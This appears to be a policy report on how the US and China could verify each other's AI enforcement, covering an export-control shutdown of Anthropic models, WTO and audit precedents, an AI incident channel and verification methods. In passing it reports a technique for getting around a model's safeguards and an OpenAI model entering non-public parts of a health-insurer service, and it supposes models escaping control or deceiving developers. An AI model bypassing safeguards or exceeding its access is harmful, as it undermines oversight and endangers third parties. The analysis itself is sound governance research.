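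At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws.

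The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained new filters that it said would block the technique 99.9 percent of the time. CyberScoop reported that CAISI had stress-tested the filters, and that Anthropic expected them to interfere with a larger number of harmless coding requests.

Anthropic's shutdown of Mythos access is among the best evidence of American enforcement that Beijing has. Anyone in a country where Anthropic operates could see that the product was unavailable, and the shutdown came at great cost to a company that publicly disagreed with the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. Chinese readers could also follow the story in state media. Xinhua's *Anthropic says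 U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), published on 1 July, explained why an order about foreigners had shut out Americans too.

The reasoning was much harder to see, because the department did not publish the letter and the public account of the technique came from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it sound minor. Anthropic said US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government found something new or changed its mind.

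The new filters are easier to check in principle. If one attempt in a thousand still got through, a tester who knew the technique would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one succeed (1 − 0.999^3000). But Anthropic monitors for such attempts and would probably close the account long before then.

A Chinese official might also doubt that the order was a safety measure. It barred foreigners and left Americans free to use the models, which is how a government keeps a technology from its rivals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. But the government lifted the order once the company had added a safeguard that applies to every user, including Americans. The case shows that Washington can stop a frontier model within hours, but not that it would do so if only Americans were at risk.

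### Federal testing that outsiders cannot see

President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing ten days before the Anthropic order. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, a comparison of the two systems for compliance officers, explains that the executive order also calls for a classified benchmark of hacking ability and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The executive order does not let the government require a licence.

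Outsiders have very little to observe. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely on 9 July after more testing. An observer in Beijing could see the 13-day delay, but companies also delay products because of bugs or chip shortages, so the delay would prove little without OpenAI's explanation.

| US government action in June 2026 | What people in Beijing could see | What they could not see |
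|---|---|---|
| Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both models stopped worldwide | The letter and the evidence behind it |
| Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | A preview for selected partners | What officials asked for, and what the tests found |
| Tested Anthropic's new filters | Anthropic's announcement, and the filters themselves | CAISI's results |
| Ordered a classified hacking benchmark | That the order calls for one | The tasks, the scores and the models that qualify |

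American officials described their role in AI model releases inconsistently. Hogue-Spears reports that a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Both statements may be accurate, since Fable 5 was under a binding order and GPT-5.6 was not. But a Chinese analyst trying to determine whether the United States licenses its strongest models would find support for either answer.

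Classifying the benchmark makes sense, because its tasks would probably be useful to attackers and developers could train on them. But it also means the government's most thorough tests of American models will be almost invisible abroad, while its tests of Chinese models appear on a public website.

### Whether the products will stay available

Such testing depends on access, and both governments have considered restricting that access. The United States has lifted its June controls, and foreigners can use Fable 5 again wherever Anthropic offers it. The law behind the controls has not changed, so the Commerce Department could issue a similar order with as little warning. Chinese testers cannot use models like Mythos 5 in any case, because companies give them only to approved partners.

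It is unclear whether Chinese companies will keep publishing model weights. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Hogue-Spears. That month, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts were already warning that the rules might change. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had cautioned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support for open models might not last.

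In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, read the speech as a sign that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. As of early December, no public Chinese rule appears to forbid releasing weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights on 3 December. Neither company is among the three that Hogue-Spears lists as having met the ministry, so their releases don't show that the talks had no effect.

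If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, CAISI could no longer test their new models on its own machines and would have to use hosted services, where the developers could see its questions. The change could mean either that Beijing had begun to enforce a limit on dangerous models, which Washington might welcome, or that Chinese companies wanted to charge more for their best products. CAISI could still test weights that people have already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world when it came out in mid-June, and Kimi K3 had overtaken it at hacking by late July.

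## Two earlier disputes over Chinese enforcement: piracy law and company audits

The United States tried to check how China enforced its rules long before it began testing Chinese AI models. In the 2000s, American officials used public documents and a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to challenge China's record on piracy and counterfeiting, but they failed on their most important claim. The United States also spent more than a decade seeking access to the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges, and obtained it after Congress threatened to expel the companies.

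### Asking for the cases behind the statistics

In April 2005 China's State Council published a paper on intellectual property that gave the number of piracy and counterfeiting cases its authorities had handled. The United States wanted to know what had happened in those cases. In October the United States, Japan and Switzerland asked China in writing for information about its rulings, as members may do under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. USTR, the office of the US Trade Representative, said it wanted to "pinpoint exactly where the enforcement system is breaking down".

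In the United States' *Request for Information Pursuant to Article 63.3 of the TRIPS Agreement* (2005), American officials complained that China had mostly given "aggregate numbers". They asked six things about the cases from 2001 to 2004:

1. Which law had the offender broken?
2. What penalty did the authorities impose, and did they carry it out?
3. Which authority handled the case, where, and in what year?
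4. Did officials pass the case to the police or prosecutors, and did a prosecution follow?
5. Was the owner of the right foreign?
6. What was the product?

The CAC's campaign notices leave most of the same questions unanswered. The figure of 5.61 million items removed in the summer of 2026 is not broken down by province, legal basis or penalty. Beijing could make a similar complaint about California, whose annual incident figures will be anonymous totals by law.

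China refused the US request for details of its intellectual property enforcement cases. *USTR Clarifies Demand For Details On China’s IPR Enforcement Cases* (New, 2006) reports China's objections that the request covered an unwieldy number of cases and did not specify which ones mattered or why. The United States replied that China had picked the cases itself when it cited them as proof of enforcement. China also argued that the treaty let members request information but did not require anyone to provide it. It made the same argument to the EU in September 2020, according to the blog China IPR.

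### Why the panel wanted more evidence

The United States filed a formal complaint in April 2007. Its most important claim concerned the thresholds at which piracy becomes a crime in China. A person who used one counterfeit trademark generally faced prosecution only if the business reached 50,000 yuan (then about $6,250) or the profit reached 30,000 yuan. For copyright, 500 illegal copies were enough, down from 1,000 shortly before the complaint. China confirmed that it could not prosecute anyone who met none of the thresholds. USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement at the First Panel Meeting* (2008) called the thresholds "safe harbors" for pirates.

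TRIPS requires members to provide criminal penalties for deliberate counterfeiting and piracy "on a commercial scale". In *China – Measures Affecting the Protection and Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2009), the WTO panel interpreted this as the typical scale of commercial activity for a given product in a given market. The United States therefore had to show what was typical in China for each product, and that some piracy on that scale fell below China's thresholds for criminal prosecution.

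| Evidence | Who offered it | Why it did not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| The thresholds themselves, with examples such as a seller of 499 copies | United States | They show where China draws the line, but not what is typical in its markets |
| Press articles on huge malls of small shops, and figures on how fragmented Chinese retail is | United States | "Too little and too random" |
| Records of raids on shops selling pirated discs | United States | They count the discs seized, which may be a small part of a shop's trade |
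| Average revenues from China's economic census | China | They combine all kinds of product |

The raid records came from a coalition of American trade associations and covered January 2006 to November 2007. China halved the copyright threshold to 500 copies during that period, but the share of raids that found fewer copies than the limit stayed about the same. The United States took this as a sign that pirates had cut their stock to stay under the new limit. But in answer to a question from China, it then reported that nearly as large a share of the earlier raids had found fewer than 500 copies, when 500 had no legal meaning. Pirates seem to have kept small stocks all along, so the records would have looked much the same if nobody had paid attention to the threshold.

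Chinese census figures show why the size of a typical business mattered. The 50,000-yuan threshold was 0.84 percent of the average retail company's annual revenue but 29.44 percent of the average household shop's. If each sold only fakes, the company would reach it in about three days and the shop in about three and a half months. The panel could not tell from the census which kind of seller was typical for any product.

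The panel gave the press articles no weight because they were uncorroborated and mostly anecdotal. The United States answered that it had asked China for better information in 2005, and that China had told it to look at official websites, newspapers and magazines. But the panel saw no sign that good evidence would have been hard to get. American exhibits on other points included a market report on DVD prices and data from Nintendo, but the United States had not used them for this argument, and the panel refused to search the exhibits and make the argument on its behalf.

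Court judgments caused a similar problem. The United States argued that Chinese courts counted only finished goods towards the thresholds, and China produced a judgment in which a court had counted unfinished parts. The United States called that case an "outlier" but could not show that it was unusual, because it had supplied no judgments of its own on the point. China chose which judgments to produce, much as the CAC chooses its "typical cases".

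### What outsiders could prove

The United States won two other claims, which it could prove largely from the text of Chinese rules. China's copyright law denied protection to works that failed official content review, and its customs rules let officials auction seized counterfeits after removing the trademark. The United States did not have to show how often either happened. USTR's *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel Report in China* (2009) also stressed that the panel had largely accepted the US reading of "commercial scale", though the panel wanted more evidence about the thresholds.

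None of the three claims tested whether Chinese police and prosecutors enforced the law. The panel examined which acts China had to make criminal and made no finding on any duty to prosecute. It also wrote that measuring piracy in China was not its task. The most thorough American challenge to Chinese enforcement in that period was therefore mainly about the text of Chinese law.

A later European case shows that outsiders can sometimes prove that an unwritten practice exists. Chinese courts had begun to order foreign owners of patents essential to technical standards, such as those for mobile phones, not to sue over those patents in other countries. The EU argued that this was a national policy, citing five court decisions and the support they had received from China's Supreme People's Court and a standing committee of its legislature. In *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*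 (2025), WTO arbitrators agreed that the policy existed and found that it broke the TRIPS rules on patent owners' exclusive rights and on their right to license their patents. Two other EU claims against the policy failed.

Two features of that dispute made proof easier. The orders bound foreign companies, which knew what the courts had forbidden. Chinese courts were also proud of the policy, and a provincial high court had listed one of the orders among its top ten cases of 2020. An outsider might prove something about the CAC's filing procedure in the same way, because Apple has been through it and knows what officials asked. But Apple has good reason to keep quiet, because it sells many phones in China.

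The European case also weakened China's argument that it never has to answer requests for information. The panel found that China should have been ready to supply one item the EU had requested, a basic description of a set of court rules, and China did not appeal that finding. But the American request in 2005 relied mainly on a separate sentence of the treaty, which covers access to specific rulings. The panel did not decide the EU's claim under that sentence, for procedural reasons.

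Both disputes were slow. More than three years passed between the American request and the panel's report, and almost five between China's reply to the EU and the award. Evidence about AI that took as long would describe models no longer in use.

### A decade outside the auditors' files

An auditor checks a company's accounts and signs an opinion on them. Investors can read the opinion, but not the working papers that show what the auditor checked. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects those papers for companies on American exchanges, and does so in more than 50 jurisdictions. For a long time, Chinese authorities would not let it do so fully in mainland China and Hong Kong, a stand-off that the law firm Orrick (2022) says lasted more than a decade.

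Beijing objected mainly that working papers, especially those of state-owned companies, could contain state secrets. A securities law in force since March 2020 also barred people from giving such documents to foreign regulators without permission. Agreements to cooperate had not solved the problem. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021) quotes the board's complaint that Chinese authorities kept taking positions that prevented it from completing such agreements or carrying them out.

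Congress put pressure on China to allow audit inspections by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reported for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were obstructing it, the Securities and Exchange Commission would ban trading in the affected companies' shares. The first such finding, in December 2021, covered 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. PCAOB announced at the time that 15 of its registered firms there had signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion.

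China softened its position in April 2022, four months after that finding, and signed an agreement on 26 August. Erica Williams, who chaired the board, said in PCAOB (2022) that the access was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created. She had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports her claim, since negotiation alone had failed for more than ten years.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

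A signed agreement was not enough for the board. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) sets out three conditions for complete access:

1. The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
2. Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need.
3. They can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 staff then tested these terms in Hong Kong between September and November 2022. They chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and told neither that it had been chosen until after the agreement was signed. They examined eight audits, deliberately including types that Chinese authorities had previously kept from them, such as audits of large state-owned companies. When one firm disclosed new information on the first day, the inspectors added another audit. The board said they received every document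 they asked for, without redactions.

On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction, which spared roughly 200 companies from possible removal. Going Concern, an accounting news site, quotes the board's warning that this was no "clean bill of health" for the audit firms.

The PCAOB reported on 10 May 2023 that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits. In each of the seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. CFO Dive lists weaknesses in auditors' independence and in the testing of controls, revenue, goodwill and journal entries.

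No one could have learned this from the published opinions, because an auditor who has done too little work signs much the same opinion as one who has done enough. The working papers are far better evidence of how carefully the work was done, because an auditor who never tested a company's revenue figures will usually have no record of a test.

A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were false. The inspectors chose the audits partly because they looked risky, so the rate of seven deficient audits out of eight is probably higher than the rate across all the firms' audits. However, the two firms held about 40 percent of the market for auditing such companies, according to Rappler (2023). Ho (2023), in *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems*, reports the board's comment that it often finds problems when it inspects a firm for the first time, so the Chinese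 firms may have been no worse than newcomers elsewhere.

The inspections also tested the firms against American requirements, and the board did not assess China's regulators. The seven weak audits are only slight evidence that Chinese supervision of the firms was lax, because first inspections find similar problems in countries whose regulators are not accused of neglect.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

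In both disputes, the published record could look the same whether or not anyone had done the work behind it, and this is also true of much AI regulation. DeepSeek's filing entry would read the same after a rigorous test or a careless one. An American company's summary of its risk assessments may also reveal little about how thorough they were. An inspector with the underlying files could often tell how carefully the work had been done.

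The board's three conditions are also a useful test of any access to AI developers. METR's investigation at OpenAI failed the first because OpenAI chose the dates, and the second because OpenAI could redact the report. If California's complaint is accurate, the access its attorney general had received did not meet the second condition either, because the messages were redacted and the other material was already public.

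### Where it breaks down

The largest difference is leverage. Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and Washington could cut off their access to it. DeepSeek does not need an American stock listing, and anyone can download its models. Washington's strongest source of leverage is probably its control over advanced chips, but those controls exist to hold back Chinese AI, and Washington would have to loosen them to reward an inspection. Beijing has even less leverage, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China and it therefore cannot threaten to expel them.

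The audit inspectors also had an established method. American standards define what counts as enough audit evidence, and the board had applied them around the world. The United States and China have no agreed standard for an adequate AI safety assessment. An American allowed to read the CAC's file on a chatbot would mostly find tests of what it says about politics, and could hardly call the file deficient for lacking tests on biological weapons if Chinese rules did not require them.

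Less was at stake for national security, too. Even a state-owned company's working papers are mostly financial, and the board's staff took copies away with them. Records of a frontier model test might show how to attack a computer network or get around the model's safeguards, and they could also help a competitor. A government might reasonably refuse to let foreign inspectors keep them, or even read them unredacted.

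Finally, both disputes examined only the Chinese side. China did not ask to inspect American auditors in return, and the piracy case concerned only Chinese law. The American position was simple because Washington gave up nothing of its own. An AI arrangement would probably have to run both ways, as would the current proposals for inspection and verification, and Washington would then face the same objections about secrecy that Beijing raised for years. The arrangement would also have to involve California, whose law does not provide for sharing its confidential reports with foreign governments.

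Mutual access could make up for some of the missing leverage, because each government would have to open its files to see the other's. But that bargain would be easier to abandon than the audit arrangement. The board can issue a new finding whenever Chinese authorities obstruct it, and about 200 companies have a direct financial interest in avoiding that. A government that ended an exchange of AI inspections would no longer be able to observe the other country's regulators, and it might accept that loss if it had something to hide.

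## The US-China incident channel and proposals for checking each other's claims

American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit files because Washington could threaten to expel Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. On AI, the two governments have started with a promise to talk and to warn each other when something goes badly wrong, which requires no such threat. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to this during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026.

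### Two accounts of one agreement

Each government published its own description. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and Chinese texts.

| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
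| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese statement still used "AI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The term usually means a machine far beyond human ability, so an official who took it literally could decide that a runaway coding agent was not an "SI incident". This misreading is unlikely, but a written definition would rule it out.

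The bigger problem is that, as Berkowitz noted in September, nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public threshold for alerts, and no information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

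American officials have described more ambitious plans than Chinese officials have. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing models and set up a direct alert line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), by Shi and Liu of the state news agency Xinhua, reported that he had mentioned the dialogue and left out the alert line. China's foreign ministry had said in September that it was willing to keep talking to Washington, but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

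### The exchange due in November

The dialogue had already met once. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (It was the first under the trade mechanism. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and that meeting led to no regular series.)

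Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

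The Chinese readout is compatible with the American account but does not mention the military commitment, which comes from the American side. According to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for more communication on the security risks of AI and said the technology must always remain under human control. The military commitment is also very hard to check, since a drone strike that an officer approved looks the same from outside as one that software launched alone.

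It is unclear whether officials also held the promised session of the AI dialogue. Neither of these accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a separate session or reports any progress on the incident channel. The American and Chinese leaders may have counted their own conversation as the promised session.

### Following a warning through the channel

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese and the US-China channel had been running, the channel might have had to handle this kind of incident.

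OpenAI would first have had to notice the event, which is doubtful given its record that summer. It would then have had to tell a government, which California's incident rule would not have required, and a voluntary report to the state might never have reached the White House. Someone in Washington would have had to judge the event serious without a published threshold, and then send a message to an office that neither government has named.

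In the other direction, China's short deadlines for reporting cyberattacks would help, but they would not clearly apply to a model that escaped its developer's control without doing damage.

Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. With invented numbers, say the developer notices half of all serious incidents, reports 40 percent of those to a government, officials judge 70 percent of the reports serious enough to pass on, and they actually send 80 percent of the warnings. Then

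0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.11

and about one incident in nine reaches the other capital. Better equipment at either end of the line would hardly change this. A law that raised the reporting step from 40 to 90 percent would more than double the result, to about 25 percent.

Neither government's September description of the channel mentions a domestic reporting rule. The obvious way to link the channel to domestic reporting would be to require developers to tell their national government about any incident that affects a foreign country, and to give the government a fixed deadline for deciding whether to pass the report on. The United States would need an act of Congress or an arrangement with California to do this. China could probably do it by amending the CAC's reporting rules.

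When one government does warn the other, the recipient can check the claim only as far as the warning's details allow. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a particular server on a particular date, Chinese engineers could look in the server's logs. If it said only that a laboratory had lost control of a model for six hours and then regained it, Beijing would have nothing to examine.

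Accidents that cross borders are the easiest to check, as the Chernobyl disaster showed in 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident, and later that year governments adopted a convention that requires members to notify others of nuclear accidents with effects abroad. An AI agent also leaves traces abroad if it breaks into foreign computers, but not if it deceives its developer on the developer's own machines.

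A recipient may also doubt the motive for a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Conversely, a government caught hacking could use the channel to blame a runaway model, and the recipient would struggle to disprove the claim.

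One easy safeguard is to use the channel regularly, even when nothing is wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact in the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send each other test messages around the clock, so each side knows that someone is at the other end. Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have been less reliable. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials by telephone for hours.

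Even a well-run channel would mostly carry news of accidents, and an accident does not reveal whether a regulator is doing its job. It would help if each alert also included how the government found out and what it then ordered the company to do. For example, an alert might read, "The developer reported this on 5 July under its legal duty, and we ordered it to stop testing on 6 July." The other government could compare this claim about enforcement with the company's later statements or with the product itself, at least when the developer makes public statements.

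### Making a regulator's records checkable

Most evidence about domestic enforcement stays in files that the other country cannot open. Several methods could let it check parts of those files, but they differ greatly in cost and in how much work remains.

| Method | Main cost | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed report formats | Staff time, and some embarrassment | Possible now, but the two governments have announced no common format |
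| Sealed records opened later | Almost nothing to seal, some secrecy to open | The mathematics is standard, and no AI regulator is known to use it this way |
| Auditors accepted by both | Salaries, security vetting, months of negotiation | Outside evaluators work inside some American companies, by invitation |
| Joint tests | Computing time, and exposure of test questions | Allied governments do this, but the United States and China do not |
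| Monitoring of computing hardware | New devices in data centres, and years of research | Parts exist, but no system that two rival states would both trust |

**Report formats.** A common format could supply the pass rate that the CAC's notices lack, by requiring a full account for each period:

pending at the start + received = approved + sent back + withdrawn + pending at the end

The CAC issued 133 approvals in September and October. A full account of those months, with invented figures for the rest, might show 400 cases pending at the start, 200 received, 133 approved, 150 sent back, 17 withdrawn and 300 still pending at the end. The next notice would have to open with 300. A regulator that made up such figures would have to keep them consistent for years, while each applicant knew the true outcome of its own case. California could publish the same kind of account for the incident reports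 it receives.

The weakness of consistency checks is that a patient government can still make its false records agree with one another. Governments also tend to neglect voluntary reporting. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and related activities, but for many years fewer than half filed one.

**Sealed records.** A regulator can commit itself to a record without showing it to anyone. When the CAC finished a case, it would run the file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any document into a short code. Changing a single comma changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the document. The regulator would publish

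code = H(file + random number)

and keep both the file and the random number secret. The random number matters because a short file might say only "passed" or "failed", and a rival could otherwise hash both words and see which one matched.

A year later the rival would pick some cases at random, the regulator would open those files, and anyone could recompute their codes. The regulator could not know in advance which files it would have to show, so it would need a proper one for every case. If a fraction f of the files were shams, k random draws would miss all of them with a probability of about (1 − f)^k. If 20 percent were shams, ten draws would miss them all about 11 percent of the time, and twenty draws about 1 percent.

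A matching code proves that nobody altered the file after the sealing date, but not that the file was true originally, and AI has made it easy to write plausible test reports. So the file should contain something an outsider can repeat, such as the questions and the model's exact answers.

Open-weight models allow an even simpler check. The regulator could publish a hash of the weights it tested, which is a short code computed from the file, and anyone who had downloaded the model could see whether it was the same version. Hugging Face already shows a hash for each large file. This would settle which DeepSeek model officials examined. It would not work for services that run only on the company's machines, and it would miss any filters added on top of the model.

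The two governments could agree on an auditor from a third country, or a pair of auditors with one from each side, to read the regulator's files in the regulator's office. The auditors could take away only the answers to questions agreed beforehand, such as "Did officials test this version before approving it?" and "Did any company fail, and what happened next?" Each answer would take a sentence. Nuclear inspection offers a precedent for letting governments help choose auditors, since they can object to individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes.

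The closest example in AI is METR's six days at OpenAI, but METR was there as the company's guest and examined the company's conduct. Nothing comparable seems to exist for a regulator. Few auditors have the skill to judge a frontier model test. Many of them have worked for the companies, and the rest would be attractive recruits for an intelligence service. A hostile regulator could also show visiting auditors a false set of files, which is one reason to combine auditors with sealed records.

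**Joint tests.** In August and September 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. Each side wanted to know whether the other's instruments gave reliable figures. A similar exercise with AI could start with an open-weight model that both governments already have. American and Chinese testers would run the same questions with the same settings and compare scores. CAISI's own published scores for one model on one test differ by a few points, so two rival laboratories will disagree too, and it would be better to find out why before anything depends on the scores.

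This tells each side about the other's measurements, and only indirectly about its enforcement. A stricter variant borrows from medical laboratories, which regularly receive samples whose contents only the sender knows. Each government would give the other's testers a few models, some with a planted defect, to see whether the official procedure caught them. The results would be good evidence of competence, but they would not show that the regulator takes the same care in its routine work. A state that shares its best hacking questions also reveals what it looks for.

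**Computing hardware.** Physical evidence of computing could help outsiders tell whether a model crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. One of Nvidia's older H100 chips performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format, and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice. Training at the threshold would then take

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 32,000 chips for ninety days, drawing roughly 45 megawatts. A satellite can find a building that size. But 45 megawatts is less than 5 percent of a one-gigawatt campus, so a run at the threshold could hide inside a large site that was openly doing other work.

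Monitors would therefore have to see what the chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. In one common design, a device records a coded trace of the traffic between chips, and the owner declares what the chips were doing. A computer that both sides trust then repeats a random part of the work and checks the result against the trace, without the owner's secrets leaving the room.

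According to the report, many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against serious attack. The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, which Nvidia denied, in a chip designed for the Chinese market. After that, a Chinese data centre is unlikely to accept an American monitoring device. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of the best Nvidia chips they can license while China builds its own, so American chips are also becoming a less reliable indicator of Chinese computing.

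A hardware check would test companies rather than regulators, but it would remove doubt about which models the law covers. That doubt is one reason a regulator's silence is hard to interpret.

### The price of openness

The main objection to these proposals is that access good enough to prove compliance may also be good enough to do harm. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure its rival, but not so much that the state becomes less safe. They find this problem among the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

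A deal is possible only if the least access that would convince the rival is no more than the most access the host can tolerate. AI seems to raise the first and lower the second. A trained model is a file, so an inspector could take the whole weapon by copying it, which is impossible with a missile. A few pages on how a company trained a model could save a competitor months. Records of safety tests list the attacks that worked. The location and layout of a data centre would help someone planning to bomb it.

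The files also contain companies' secrets. OpenAI gives information to a Californian investigator under legal compulsion, and would fight hard if it expected a copy to reach Beijing. Chinese developers would presumably feel the same about their own files, but with fewer ways to object. If a regulator shared files abroad to prove it was enforcing its rules, companies might tell it less, which would weaken that enforcement.

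Governments have refused verification on these grounds before. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors. The US objected partly because visits could expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets.

A refusal to be checked is also hard to interpret, which may be the biggest problem for a rival. A government would refuse whether it had strict enforcement and valuable secrets or lax enforcement and nothing to show.

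The best reply is that checking enforcement claims requires much less access than checking claims about weapons. To confirm that the CAC sent an application back in March, an auditor needs a date, a decision and the code of the version tested. None of these would help anyone train a model. The value of m depends on the claim and is probably low for many claims about regulators.

Inspectors have also learned to work without seeing everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover displays and put away papers during a challenge inspection, but it must try to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. From 1996 to 2002, American and Russian scientists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on detectors for checking nuclear warheads that would show only a green or red light and keep the measurements hidden. They built prototypes, but the governments never used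 them, which suggests that engineering alone is not enough to make an agreement work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, and that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. A state that wants verification soon therefore has to give up some secrecy, though research into protective devices can reduce this loss later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford University, analyses several possible agreements and ways of verifying them, because states' willingness to sign can depend on whether they can check on each other.

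### Whether AI can be verified as weapons are

Some sceptics think the comparison with arms control is wrong. Inspectors could count missiles because they are large and few and have no other use. A data centre that trains a dangerous model can also run ordinary services such as film recommendations. Developers can copy a model in hours, hide it on a few disks and improve it without a new training run. Computing thresholds are also becoming less reliable. By Anthropic's figures, a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of this year's Claude models. The riskiest use of a model may be inside the company that developed it, where there is no launch to observe.

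Two governments that wanted to cap how powerful each other's models could become would find it very hard to verify compliance today. The 2025 reports largely agree that the tools aren't ready.

The argument that AI is harder to verify than weapons is less persuasive about enforcement. There are few regulators, their offices are easy to find, and they work slowly and keep records. Checking whether an agency handled its cases properly is more like inspecting an auditor's working papers, which has been done between these two countries, than searching for a missile. The argument also understates how hard weapons are to verify. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and the West learned the details mainly from scientists who defected. AI may be closer to biological weapons than to missiles, because the equipment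 is dual-use, violations leave little trace, and verification relies heavily on insiders.

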